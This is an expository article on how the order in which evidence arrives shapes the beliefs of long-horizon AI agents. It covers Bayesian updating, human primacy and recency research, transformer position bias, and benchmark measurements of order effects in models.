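# Order Effects on Belief Formation in Long-Horizon AI Agents

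## What an order effect is and when it is an error

An order effect is a difference in a conclusion or an action that comes only from the order in which the same information arrives. In a primacy effect, earlier information has more influence than later information, and in a recency effect it has less. Psychologists have studied both for decades in groups such as jurors, auditors and military officers. Order effects are now also a concern for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a log search or a database query and reading the results. An agent on a long task receives information one piece at a time, mostly in an order that nobody chose, and that order can affect what it believes and does.

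### Where order enters a long task

Suppose an online shop starts returning errors at 14:05, and an engineer asks an agent to find the cause. The agent reads the alert, then repeatedly runs a command, reads the output and decides what to run next, perhaps hundreds of times. In one run, it learns early from the deployment history that a new release went live at 14:03, and much later that two servers still running the old release return the same errors. In another run, it learns these facts in the opposite order. The full sequence of observations and actions in a run is its trajectory. Both trajectories contain the same two facts, one that supports blaming the release and one that weakens that case.

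Order affects an agent's work through the context window, the tool loop and memory. The context window is the text a model can read at once, which includes its instructions, the tool results and its own earlier output. Each new result is added at the end, so a fact from an early step is far from where the model writes its next words. In the tool loop, what the agent has just seen influences what it checks next. An agent that has just seen the release will probably read its code changes, while one that has just seen the two old servers will probably look at the database that all the servers share. Memory matters because, when the window fills up, the software around the model may replace older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Early facts then remain only in the summary's wording.

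In an ordinary run, a text's position in the context, the step at which the agent first reads it, and the amount of context accumulated by then all change together, but they can vary separately. If the software pastes the deployment history back in at step 60, the text has a new position, though the agent first read it at step 3. If the engineer attaches a 300-page manual at the start of the task, the agent still first reads the deployment history at step 3, but with much more context already accumulated. A test that shuffles facts within a single prompt varies only their position, so it cannot by itself show what happens when an agent discovers those facts in a different order.

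The agent's conclusion can also take two forms. Its stated belief is the probability or position it gives when asked, and its belief shown in action is the position its actions imply. The two can differ. For example, an agent may say there is a 50% chance that the release is to blame and still roll it back.

### The Bayesian standard

Whether an order effect is an error depends on whether the order carried any information. In the simplest case, it carried none.

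Let H be the hypothesis that the new release caused the errors. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner multiplies the odds on H by the Bayes factor of each new item, which is the probability of seeing that item if H is true divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, call the consequence path independence: with independent pieces of evidence, updating one at a time and updating on everything at once lead to the same final belief. Logarithms make the reason plain, because they turn the multiplication into a sum:

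log-odds after n items = prior log-odds + log BF₁ + log BF₂ + … + log BFₙ

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Suppose the agent starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The timing of the release has a Bayes factor of 3, and the errors on the old servers have a Bayes factor of 1/3. If the agent reads about the timing first, its odds go to 3 to 1 (75%), then back to 1 to 1 (50%). If it reads about the old servers first, its odds go to 1 to 3 (25%), then back to 1 to 1. After one fact, the beliefs in the two runs correctly differ by 50 percentage points, and an agent that has to act then may reasonably do different things in each run. If the beliefs still differ after the agent has read both facts, it has made a reasoning error.

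The change in log-odds that one item causes is its weight of evidence. Researchers often measure it in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 3 equals about 4.8 decibans, and a factor of 1/3 about −4.8. The same 4.8 decibans raise a belief from 50% to 75%, but from 90% only to 96.4%, so percentages obscure the weight of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses decibans in its order test, which places one compelling item at different positions in an otherwise identical context. The test takes the model's belief when the item comes first and subtracts its mean belief when the item comes later. A positive difference is a form of primacy.

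Simple addition assumes that the items are independent once the truth of H is fixed, but items in real logs often aren't. If an agent reads an alert and an email that merely forwards the alert, whichever it reads first should move its belief, and the other should hardly move it. The weight of each item therefore depends on its place in the sequence. The total still does not, because the two weights must add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of both items together if H is true to their probability together if H is false. This requires only that the evidence be exchangeable, meaning that its order carries no information. (Formally, it is enough that every ordering of the same items is equally probable under each hypothesis.) So an item that moves a belief less when it comes second doesn't prove an order effect. Testing for one requires comparing the final beliefs that different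 orders produce after the whole set.

A reasoner can also be badly calibrated without showing any order effect. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* separates the two errors with a weighted version of Bayes' rule, in which one weight applies to the log-odds the reasoner already holds and the other to the new evidence. If every new item counts for half of what it should, the reasoner learns too slowly but reaches the same belief in every order. Biswas and colleagues found roughly this degree of slowness in 240 people who were judging the accuracy of an AI system. Order matters when the existing belief gets too little weight. With a weight of 0.8 on that belief, an agent ends at 44.5% if it reads the release timing before the old-server errors, and at 55.5% if it reads them in the reverse order. Each update reduces the influence of earlier evidence, which produces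 a recency effect even if the agent remembers everything.

### The belief-adjustment model of human judgement

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a standard account of order effects in people in 1992, the belief-adjustment model. A person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, s(xₖ) is the strength of the item as the person rates it, R is a reference point, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. In evaluation mode, the person judges whether a single hypothesis is true, R is 0, and strengths run from −1 to +1. In estimation mode, the person tracks a quantity, as in a moving average, and compares each item with the current belief. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the evaluation-mode weights as Sₖ₋₁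 for an item that counts against the hypothesis and 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for an item that counts in favour. The full model multiplies these by two constants, α and β, which Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, describe as a person's sensitivity to negative and to positive evidence.

Set both constants to 1 and start from 0.5. An item of strength +0.5 adds half of the remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.75. An item of strength −0.5 then removes half of the current belief, which leaves 0.375. In the reverse order the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises by half of the remaining 0.75, to 0.625. The intermediate values happen to match those of the Bayesian agent above, which makes the two easy to compare:

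| Reasoner and order | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, favourable item first | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, unfavourable item first | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Belief adjustment, favourable item first | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Belief adjustment, unfavourable item first | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The cause is a contrast effect. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues summarise the hypothesis that an unfavourable item lowers a strong belief by more than it would lower a weak one, because the strong belief has further to fall. For one favourable item of strength a and one unfavourable item of strength b, the gap between the two final beliefs is α × β × a × b, whatever the starting belief. Here the gap is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

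This formula predicts that the gap grows as the two items become stronger in opposite directions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency with inconsistent evidence, and more of it when the items were further apart. The formula also predicts no gap when all the evidence points the same way. Two favourable items of strengths a and c multiply the distance to certainty by 1 − a and 1 − c, and the product is the same in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this second prediction to auditors, whose work is largely weighing one document after another.

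Hogarth and Einhorn also distinguished two ways of asking for a judgement, and anyone who tests a language model must choose between them too. In step-by-step judging, the person gives a belief after every item, as in the worked case, and the model predicts recency for a short series of mixed evidence. In end-of-sequence judging, the person answers once, after the last item. For a short series of simple items, the model then predicts primacy, because the person forms an impression from the early items and adjusts it only once for the combined effect of the rest. When the items are complex, it predicts recency under both methods because, they reasoned, people cannot hold that much in mind until the end and so adjust as they go. A long series shifts judgements towards primacy under both methods, because new items change people's beliefs less and less.

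### Primacy and recency in people

*Forming Impressions of Personality* (Asch, 1946) is the classic demonstration of primacy. Asch read people a list of a stranger's traits, with the favourable ones either first or last, and people who heard the favourable traits first formed a better impression. The effect has held up only modestly; a later study in FORRT's record of replication attempts, also titled *Forming impressions of personality*, found a small primacy effect.

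Recency is easier to find when people report a belief after each item and the items conflict. Wang and colleagues had 140 students play the commander of a naval ship who must decide whether an approaching aircraft is friendly. The students learned in turn whether the aircraft was on a commercial route and whether it had answered a warning, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Before any training, their average rating was 41.9 when a favourable item came before an unfavourable one and 50.8 when the order was reversed. The students then worked through blocks of 36 cases with feedback, and the gap had disappeared by the third block. Wang and colleagues attribute this to confidence, arguing that people with more experience overreact less to the last item.

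That result is encouraging but fragile. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments with a very similar aircraft task in which order effects persisted despite such learning. The 1993 study also found that recency persisted after training. Practice may help in some settings, but it does not reliably prevent order effects.

Researchers also disagree about whether to expect primacy or recency. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that some studies favour each, and that it is not clear which experimental factors are responsible. Adelman's work with Patriot air-defence officers, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, suggests one plausible factor. People show primacy when they can explain the latest information away, and recency when they cannot. Memory seems to matter less than one might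 guess. People do recall the beginning and end of a series better than its middle, but *Evaluating the validity of testimony* treats this separately from the influence of early information on how people judge what follows. Wang and colleagues, reviewing older experiments, report that beliefs were largely independent of which items people could recall.

An average order effect can also hide large differences between people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed people four signals one at a time, three that agreed and one that conflicted with them, and varied when the conflicting signal came. Only a quarter to a third of people showed order dependence, and their beliefs were between 25 and 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last. The rest showed almost none. Sarnoff also tested whether people update from a belief they have built up themselves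 in the same way as from the same number given to them as a starting point. Bayes' rule requires this, but people in both groups failed to do it. Someone can therefore show almost no order effect and still update incorrectly, which is relevant to agents that resume work from a summary.

### When order should count

Much of what an agent reads is not exchangeable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the order of incoming evidence often carries important information about what an event means. In the server failure, for example, a release that went live two minutes after the first errors could not have caused them.

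Sometimes a newer reading replaces an older one. If a disk was 97% full at 14:10 and 40% full at 14:40, after a clean-up, an agent reporting the disk's current state should use the 40% figure. The newer reading is the one taken later, which may not be the one the agent reads last. If the agent opens the 14:40 reading before the 14:10 one and reports 97% because it read that number last, it has made a recency error. When each reading includes its timestamp, the order in which the agent reads them should not change its answer.

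Corrections work in much the same way. Suppose a colleague writes that the deployment clock was an hour fast, so the release really went live at 13:03. The agent should take back most of the 4.8 decibans it added for the timing. An agent that reads the correction before the deployment history should never add that amount, and both should end at the same belief. This holds only if the correction identifies what it corrects, because a message such as "ignore the last result" can refer to a different result when it is moved.

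The possibility of change also makes some human experiments harder to interpret. In a common design, described in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, people see a cause that produces an effect in the first half of the trials and prevents it in the second half, or the reverse, so its average effect is zero. A final judgement that leans towards the second half counts as recency. But someone who thinks the relation changed midway, and takes the question to be about the present, is right to lean that way. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that the order of questions can also affect the answers of someone who follows Bayes' rule, if they already believe the two questions are correlated.

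Order carries a different kind of information when the source chose it. In a game designed by Barnett and colleagues, two contestants can see five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant earns a reward if a judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, the other if the judge decides it is below, and each may show the judge one stick. Suppose the "long" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If the stick had been picked at random, the expected average of all five would be 5.2 inches, slightly in that contestant's favour. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four must be shorter than 6 inches, and the expected average drops to about 4. It can therefore be correct to treat weak evidence from a motivated source as evidence against the source's claim.

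The 723 participants behaved much as this reasoning suggests. About two thirds of them expected a contestant to show the strongest stick first. When that stick was weak, their mean belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral. Participants without this expectation averaged 50.1. The experiment also produced an ordinary recency effect. After both contestants had shown equally strong sticks for opposite sides, participants gave more weight to the second stick.

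An agent reading a supplier's account of an outage is in a similar position to the judge. Suppliers usually open with their best excuse, so an agent that sees a feeble one first learns something it would not have learned from the same sentence on page four. If a tester shuffles the paragraphs and tells the agent, the order no longer provides that information, and the agent should reach the same conclusion in every order. But if the agent isn't told, its conclusion may reasonably change with the order, because the tester has given it a false clue.

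## How position in the context changes what a model uses

A language model can fall short of the Bayesian standard because it uses some parts of its context more than others, which researchers call position bias. In the server failure example, if the deployment history is in a part of the context that the model uses poorly, the timing of the release will hardly affect the answer, however strong that evidence is. Position bias comes partly from how models are built and partly from what they learn in training, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

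### Attention and the causal mask

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model gives the tokens it can draw on weights that add up to 1, then mixes their information in those proportions. The model chooses the next token from the numbers for the last token, so a fact earlier in the text can affect the answer only if attention moves information about it to that last token.

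The causal mask is a rule that lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens, but never on later ones. Autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and include nearly all of today's chatbots and agents, use it because the later text does not exist yet when they write. If an agent reads a deployment history at step 3 and learns at step 60 that the old servers are failing too, the model's internal representation of the step 60 text can reflect the deployment history, but its representation of the deployment history can never reflect the news about the old servers.

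Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed the effect of stacking many such layers. An early token can influence the last token directly or through any token in between, and each extra layer adds more indirect routes. They proved that in a network made only of attention layers, regardless of the text's meaning, influence shifts towards the first token as layers are added, until in the limit the first token has all of it. Letting each token see only a fixed number of its predecessors slows this shift but does not stop it. When they trained small networks on data that favoured no position, the deeper networks were still more biased towards the start.

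### What favours late text

Residual connections are one reason real models do not put all their weight on the first token. Each layer adds its result to the numbers a token already has instead of replacing them, so the last token keeps some of its own content through every layer.

Position encodings, which give the model information about word order, can also favour late text. A method called ALiBi lowers the attention score of a token in proportion to its distance. After t layers, by Wu and colleagues' calculation, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

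C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

where m is the penalty per token. The first factor counts the routes and grows with distance, while the second shrinks with it. Influence therefore peaks at about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 285 after 30. Many newer models use RoPE instead, which rotates the numbers for each token by an angle that depends on its position. Under simplifying conditions this also makes attention fall with distance, but far more gently.

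In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine the mask, the residual connections and the encodings in one theory. In ten pretrained models, they measured how much each layer's attention step contributes relative to its residual connection, and used this to predict how much each position influences the next word. The mean distance between the predicted and measured influence profiles, as a share of the text's length, was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory with attention alone. Many of the profiles were U-shaped, with the most influence at the two ends. The main test used texts of only 256 tokens, and the team leaves open how such a profile leads to failures on actual tasks.

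Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, tracked four models layer by layer on ten-word windows and found that recency grew with depth, while primacy was slight and faded. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that depth favours early text, because they measured how much the activations at each position in a given layer contribute to the prediction. By the upper layers, attention has copied much of the early text's information into later positions, and in the last layer only the final position feeds the prediction. The method can therefore credit an early word's influence to a late position.

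### The exact theory

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, asked how much of the U-shape exists before a model has learned anything. In an untrained network the weights are random, so on average each token attends equally to everything it can see. Let x be a token's relative position, running from 0 at the start of the context to 1 at the last token. Without residual connections, its influence on the last token after H layers is

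influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the last token takes an unweighted average of the whole text, so every position has influence 1. With two layers, it averages over tokens that have each already averaged the text up to their own position. If positions run from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, a token at x contributes through every later position y, and each of these passes on a share of 1/y. Integrating 1/y from x to 1 gives the token's total influence, ln(1/x). Each further layer repeats this step.

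For residual connections, Chowdhury gives attention a share α of each layer's output and leaves 1 − α for what the token already had. Along any route through the network, some number r of the H layers then average while the rest pass the token on unchanged, and the formula becomes a weighted sum over r:

influence(x) = Σ C(H, r) × α^r × (1 − α)^(H−r) × (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r−1)!, for r from 1 to H

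The case r = 0, in which no layer averages, adds a separate spike of (1 − α)^H on the last token alone. With α = 0.5, the two versions compare as follows:

| Layers | No residuals, x = 0.1 | No residuals, x = 0.9 | Residuals, x = 0.1 | Residuals, x = 0.9 | Spike on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.0056 | 1.57 | 0.42 | 0.125 |

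Without residual connections, after two layers a token 10% of the way into the context has 22 times the influence of a token 90% of the way in. After three layers, it has 478 times the influence. Residual connections reduce these ratios to 2 and 3.8.

They do not create a broad advantage for recent text. Influence still falls from the start to just before the end, then jumps at a single token, which in an agent's context is the last token before the model writes, not the whole of the latest tool result. Herasimchyk and colleagues make this objection and add that the spike disappears with depth. With α = 0.5 and 24 layers, it accounts for about one part in 17 million of the total influence. Chowdhury objects that their theory relies on values measured in trained models, so it cannot separate the effects of the design from the effects of what the model learned.

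Chowdhury tested the formula on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. It predicted the ranking of positions almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99), and removing RoPE made almost no difference. After ordinary training, the U-shape remained and was deeper, with influence at the peak about 1,000 times that at the lowest point, up from about 100 times. Training also spread the last token's advantage over the final 10–15% of the text and added spikes where one document ended and another began. So the model's design alone produces the early advantage and an isolated spike at the last token, while the broad recency that matters for an agent seems to come from training. These results come from one small model, with half a billion parameters, and Chowdhury does not equate influence with accuracy.

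### What training rewards

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested the role of training by training models from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns. In one task, the model had to reproduce the entire list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In another, it had to give only the last one to seven items.

GPT-2 and a small Llama model learned to recall the entire list almost perfectly, starting from the beginning, as people tend to. Training them to recall the last few items produced a recency effect. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall of the full list became U-shaped, with the first and last items recalled best. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, and the only change was that it now started at either end of the list.

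The recency here arose because the task called for the final items more often. Primacy is more surprising, because the full-list task rewarded no position over another. To find its source, the team gave that task to two other designs. An older kind of autoregressive network, which reads a list one item at a time and has no causal mask, also showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder reads the whole input in both directions before its decoder writes the answer, showed no primacy and was equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. Reading strictly in sequence therefore seems to be enough to produce primacy, with or without a mask. However, T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading direction.

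The team also looked at attention sinks, which are first tokens that draw most of the attention in part of a network despite carrying little meaning. Disrupting the layers that contained them removed the primacy effect and impaired recall of the full list, but did not significantly impair recall of the last few items.

Wu and colleagues' small networks became less accurate in the middle only when the training data favoured both the first and the last position, and not when it favoured neither. A U-shaped pattern of influence in an untrained model may therefore not be enough to make the trained model fail in the middle.

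### Lost in the middle, and what happens as the window fills

Most of this theory is meant to explain a result that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading model, answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could do worse than with none.

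Search results usually list the best match first, so a model might have good reason to trust the top of the list. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and told the model that the order was random, but the pattern stayed the same.

Those models are long obsolete, and later studies with much longer inputs often failed to find the dip. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They measured input length as a share of each model's context window, rather than in tokens as earlier studies had. Six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, answered questions about a short relevant passage placed at the start, middle or end of a long irrelevant text.

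When the input filled no more than about half the context window, the models were less accurate on information in the middle than on information at the start or end. Beyond that, accuracy for the start dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for the end held up, so the models simply favored information nearer the end. The earlier studies that found a dip in the middle had mostly used short inputs, and those that found none had used inputs of around 100,000 tokens. The change came at a similar share of the window in models with very different window sizes, so the raw number of tokens cannot explain it. Veseli and colleagues suspect that models learn the U-shaped pattern only for short texts because they mostly see those in training.

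In an agent, a fact can therefore lose influence even if its position stays the same. The deployment history from step 3 stays near the start of the context throughout the task. That is a good position while the window is fairly empty, but it may be the worst once the window is more than half full. An engineer who attaches a 300-page manual could make this change happen sooner without altering the order of any evidence. However, Veseli and colleagues did not test agents, and their models date from 2024 and early 2025. The threshold of one half may well be different in the frontier models of late 2026.

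### Is the bias mathematically unavoidable?

If the mask alone guaranteed primacy, no training could remove it. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make this claim, and extend it to anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. They assume that attention weights are never negative and that at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one. They also assume a causal mask, and an output that depends on both the content and the position of tokens. They then state three theorems:

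1. For any such model, there is some input and some reordering of it that give different probabilities for some output.
2. When an anchor comes before a question, the answer carries at least a minimum amount of information about the anchor.
3. Removing the bias exactly, by averaging over every order of n items, takes on the order of n! runs of the model.

The first theorem, called the inevitability of primacy bias, is much weaker than its name suggests. It follows almost immediately from the assumption that the output depends on position. Every useful model meets that assumption, because "the release broke the database" and "the database broke the release" mean different things. The theorem does not show that a model must react to the order of two separate log entries. It also does not establish the direction of the bias, because it defines primacy by the absolute difference between two orders,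 and a pure recency effect would satisfy that definition too.

The direction has to come from the lemma that earlier positions always receive more total attention than later ones. But its proof relies on all later tokens giving the two positions equal attention, which the lemma's assumptions do not guarantee. In a counterexample with three tokens and one layer, the first token can attend only to itself. The second gives 5% of its attention to the first and 95% to itself, and the third gives 5% to the first, 90% to the second and 5% to itself. The first token then receives 1.10 in total and the second 1.85, although the example meets every assumption of the lemma. Veseli and colleagues' results also suggest that earlier positions do not always have the advantage, since in nearly full windows models with a causal mask used the start less well than the middle.

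The anchoring theorem has a similar gap. Its proof shows, roughly, that attention carries some information from the anchor into the model's internal activations, but that information may not affect the answer. For example, if a model says the first moon landing was in 1969 whatever number came before the question, its answer contains no information about the anchor.

The factorial cost is real, but it belongs to one method. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Yet Wu, Guo and Yiu also show that averaging over k random orders leaves an error of at most 0.5/√k. By that formula, 2,500 runs bring it down to one percentage point, however many items there are. They also name a way to avoid the cost altogether, which is to let the items attend to each other in both directions. (Designs that reduce order effects, covered later, use both routes.)

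Their experiments are better evidence that the tendency is common than that it is necessary. In 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, an irrelevant number had less effect the later it came in an eight-sentence text. The published rates of anchoring range from 38% for Mistral-Large to 51% for Llama-3-70B. Both models use a causal mask, so something else must explain the difference. A weaker claim still holds, which is that nothing in a standard autoregressive model guarantees the same answer for every order of the input. The size and direction of the effect have to be measured.

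### How large the bias is in practice

The size of the bias varies a good deal between models. Rahimi and colleagues found that Llama-3 and GPT-Neo gave the first fifth of the text more than a quarter of the total importance in their early layers, while Phi-2, another small model, consistently gave it little.

The effect of position can also be small when the context resembles real use. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Their first controlled test, like the 2023 one, placed one relevant passage among four plainly unhelpful ones. As the relevant passage moved from first to fifth place, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B stayed between 79.0% and 82.7%. Across all their controlled tests, position changed accuracy by up to 5 percentage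 points.

They then used the passages that real search systems return, and position mattered even less. Putting the best passages where the model uses them most gave Qwen an accuracy of 71.7%, against 71.0% for a random order. Three Llama models showed equally small differences, none statistically significant. Position mattered little because a good search system also finds passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten results included at least one that was highly misleading. A favourable position makes these passages more harmful and good passages more helpful, so the two effects roughly cancel on average.

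This is reassuring for people building search tools, but less so for people relying on a single answer, because two orders can both score 71% while getting different questions right. The prompts also contained only five or ten passages each and asked simple factual questions, which is different from what an agent faces hundreds of steps into an investigation.

### Finding a fact and weighing it

Nearly all of these experiments test whether a model can find and use one decisive fact. Veseli and colleagues went further by pairing each reasoning question with a retrieval question about the same text. For example, a text might contain the sentences "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie". The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is. Depending on the model, the models answered 72–82% of the reasoning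 questions correctly when they got the retrieval question right, and 35–52% when they got it wrong. Position also mattered much less after a correct retrieval, and for some models hardly at all, so most of the position bias in reasoning came from failing to find the premises.

In such puzzles, a model that has found both premises only has to combine them. An agent diagnosing an outage also has to give each piece of evidence the right weight. It could quote both the release at 14:03 and the errors on the old servers, yet put the chance that the release is to blame at 70% when it reads them in one order and 50% in the other. It would get a perfect score on a retrieval test both times. The cause might be uneven attention, if the fact that gets more attention also gets more weight, or it might be a fault in how the model updates its beliefs.

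A tester can rule out a failure to find the facts by asking the agent for its probability and then for the facts behind it. The probability has to come first because restating the facts would put fresh copies at the end of the context, where models tend to use them best. If the agent reports both facts correctly regardless of the order in which it saw them, but its probabilities still differ, it found the evidence and gave it the wrong weight.

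## How models revise a belief when the same evidence is reordered

To test whether a model weighs the same facts differently in different orders, researchers need evidence short and plain enough that the model won't miss it, a stated probability, and several arrangements of the same items. The deciban-based order test in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* meets these conditions. The test is part of EDB-Bio, a benchmark that the company Edison Scientific built from 96,000 biological hypotheses. A typical hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. Published data already show whether each hypothesis is true, and half are. The model does not see the deciding result. It reads summaries of up to 16 related results, such as the same drug's effect in other cells, and gives the probability that the hypothesis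 is true.

### One result in four positions

In the order test, the model reads ten results. One is highly relevant and supports the hypothesis, and the other nine are neutral padding. The supporting result goes in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, while the padding keeps its order. The table shows how much higher the model's belief in the hypothesis is when the supporting result comes first than when it comes later, averaged over 768 hypotheses. The last column applies that difference to a belief of 50%.

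| Model | Difference (decibans) | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 (non-thinking) | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0 (non-thinking) | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
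| Ibis0 (thinking) | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Qwen3 is an open model, and Ibis0 is Edison's name for three retrained versions of it. The thinking versions write out their reasoning before they give a probability, and the non-thinking versions give one immediately. The classifier computes a number directly from the model's internal representation of the last token, without writing any text.

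Four of the seven models show primacy, two show slight recency, and GPT-5.6-sol shows no clear effect on average. Most of the differences are small. Even the classifier's 1.01 decibans are only about a fifth of the weight of the release timing in the server example. Because these are averages, a model that favours the first position for some hypotheses and later positions for others could score close to zero. A test that compared only the first and last positions would also have found no order effect for the non-thinking Ibis0, because the supporting result raised the belief equally in both.

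Writing out the reasoning moved influence from the first position towards later ones, lowering the difference by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and by 0.45 in Ibis0. The paper describes this as a reduction in bias, which is true of Qwen3, but in Ibis0 the difference went from +0.18 to −0.27, leaving the model slightly further from neutral than before. One possible cause of the shift is that the model restates the evidence as it reasons, which puts a copy of even the earliest result near the end of the context.

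Other tests suggest that the size of an order effect depends heavily on the task. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured the effect in Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions that differed in wording and cues. The model consistently favoured earlier items, but half the gap between orders was 0.17 nats in one condition and 0.88 in another, or about 0.7 and 3.8 decibans. *AMEL* (2026) found no order effect in a different setting. It placed five turns biased towards "no" at the start, at the end or throughout 50-turn conversations about code review. These turns biased the later judgements of two small models by almost the same amount wherever they were (−0.36, −0.39 and −0.38).

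### Overreaction is a separate error

EDB-Bio also tests whether a model changes its belief by the right amount. If a model raises its log-odds by 10 decibans after reading a result, the actual log-odds that such hypotheses are true should be 10 decibans higher than for hypotheses that started from the same belief and got almost no update. The slope β measures how much of the change the outcomes support. At β = 1 the updates are the right size on average, and below 1 the model overreacts.

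Every model had a slope below 1. The non-thinking Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The non-thinking Ibis0's updates were closest to the right size, with a slope of 0.89, and it was the only model whose interval included 1.

Overreaction to new evidence does not by itself produce a recency effect, because every item is new when it arrives, including the first. A model that doubles the weight of every item reaches the same belief in every order, like the slow learner in the first section. A recency effect would need something more, such as the underweighting of the existing belief described in that section. A model that overreacts can even have a primacy effect. If a result deserves 3 decibans and a model gives it 7 in first place and 6 anywhere else, the model overreacts in both cases and has a primacy effect of 1 deciban. Neither a model's slope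 nor its order effect can therefore be inferred from the other.

Edison's training reduced overreaction without always reducing primacy. It used strictly proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score only for stating its true belief. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Edison used reinforcement learning on this score to train the two Ibis0 versions that write their answers, and trained the classifier on a related rule, cross-entropy.

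A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on EDB-Bio, and neither GPT-5.6-sol nor Claude Opus 5 did significantly better. The classifier had the best score of all the models, 0.177, but it also had the largest primacy effect and a slope of only 0.41. The scoring rule is applied to each forecast separately, so a model can score well even if its answers depend on the order of the evidence. It is less clear that training made the primacy effect worse, because the classifier's interval overlaps with that of the untrained Qwen3.

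Another test averages out the effect of order. The model reads a supporting result, a copy with the direction of the effect reversed, and then both together in each order, with the answers for the two orders averaged. If weights of evidence are additive, the pair's weight should equal the sum of the two individual weights. The untrained, non-thinking Qwen3 missed this by 7.54 decibans and the classifier by 4.16. The other two Ibis0 versions missed by just under 1, and GPT-5.6-sol by 0.26. Averaging over orders therefore does not make a model's beliefs coherent. Some of the departure from additivity may be reasonable, because the two results report opposite outcomes for the same experiment, and a careful reader could take the contradiction as a reason to distrust both.

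### Entrenchment and the martingale test

Agents often seem to hold on to a belief despite the evidence against it, which researchers call entrenchment. To distinguish entrenchment from its opposite, overreaction, when nobody knows the correct belief, they use the martingale property of Bayesian updating, under which a reasoner's expected future belief equals its current one. If a reasoner can predict that the next piece of evidence will raise its belief, it should already have raised it.

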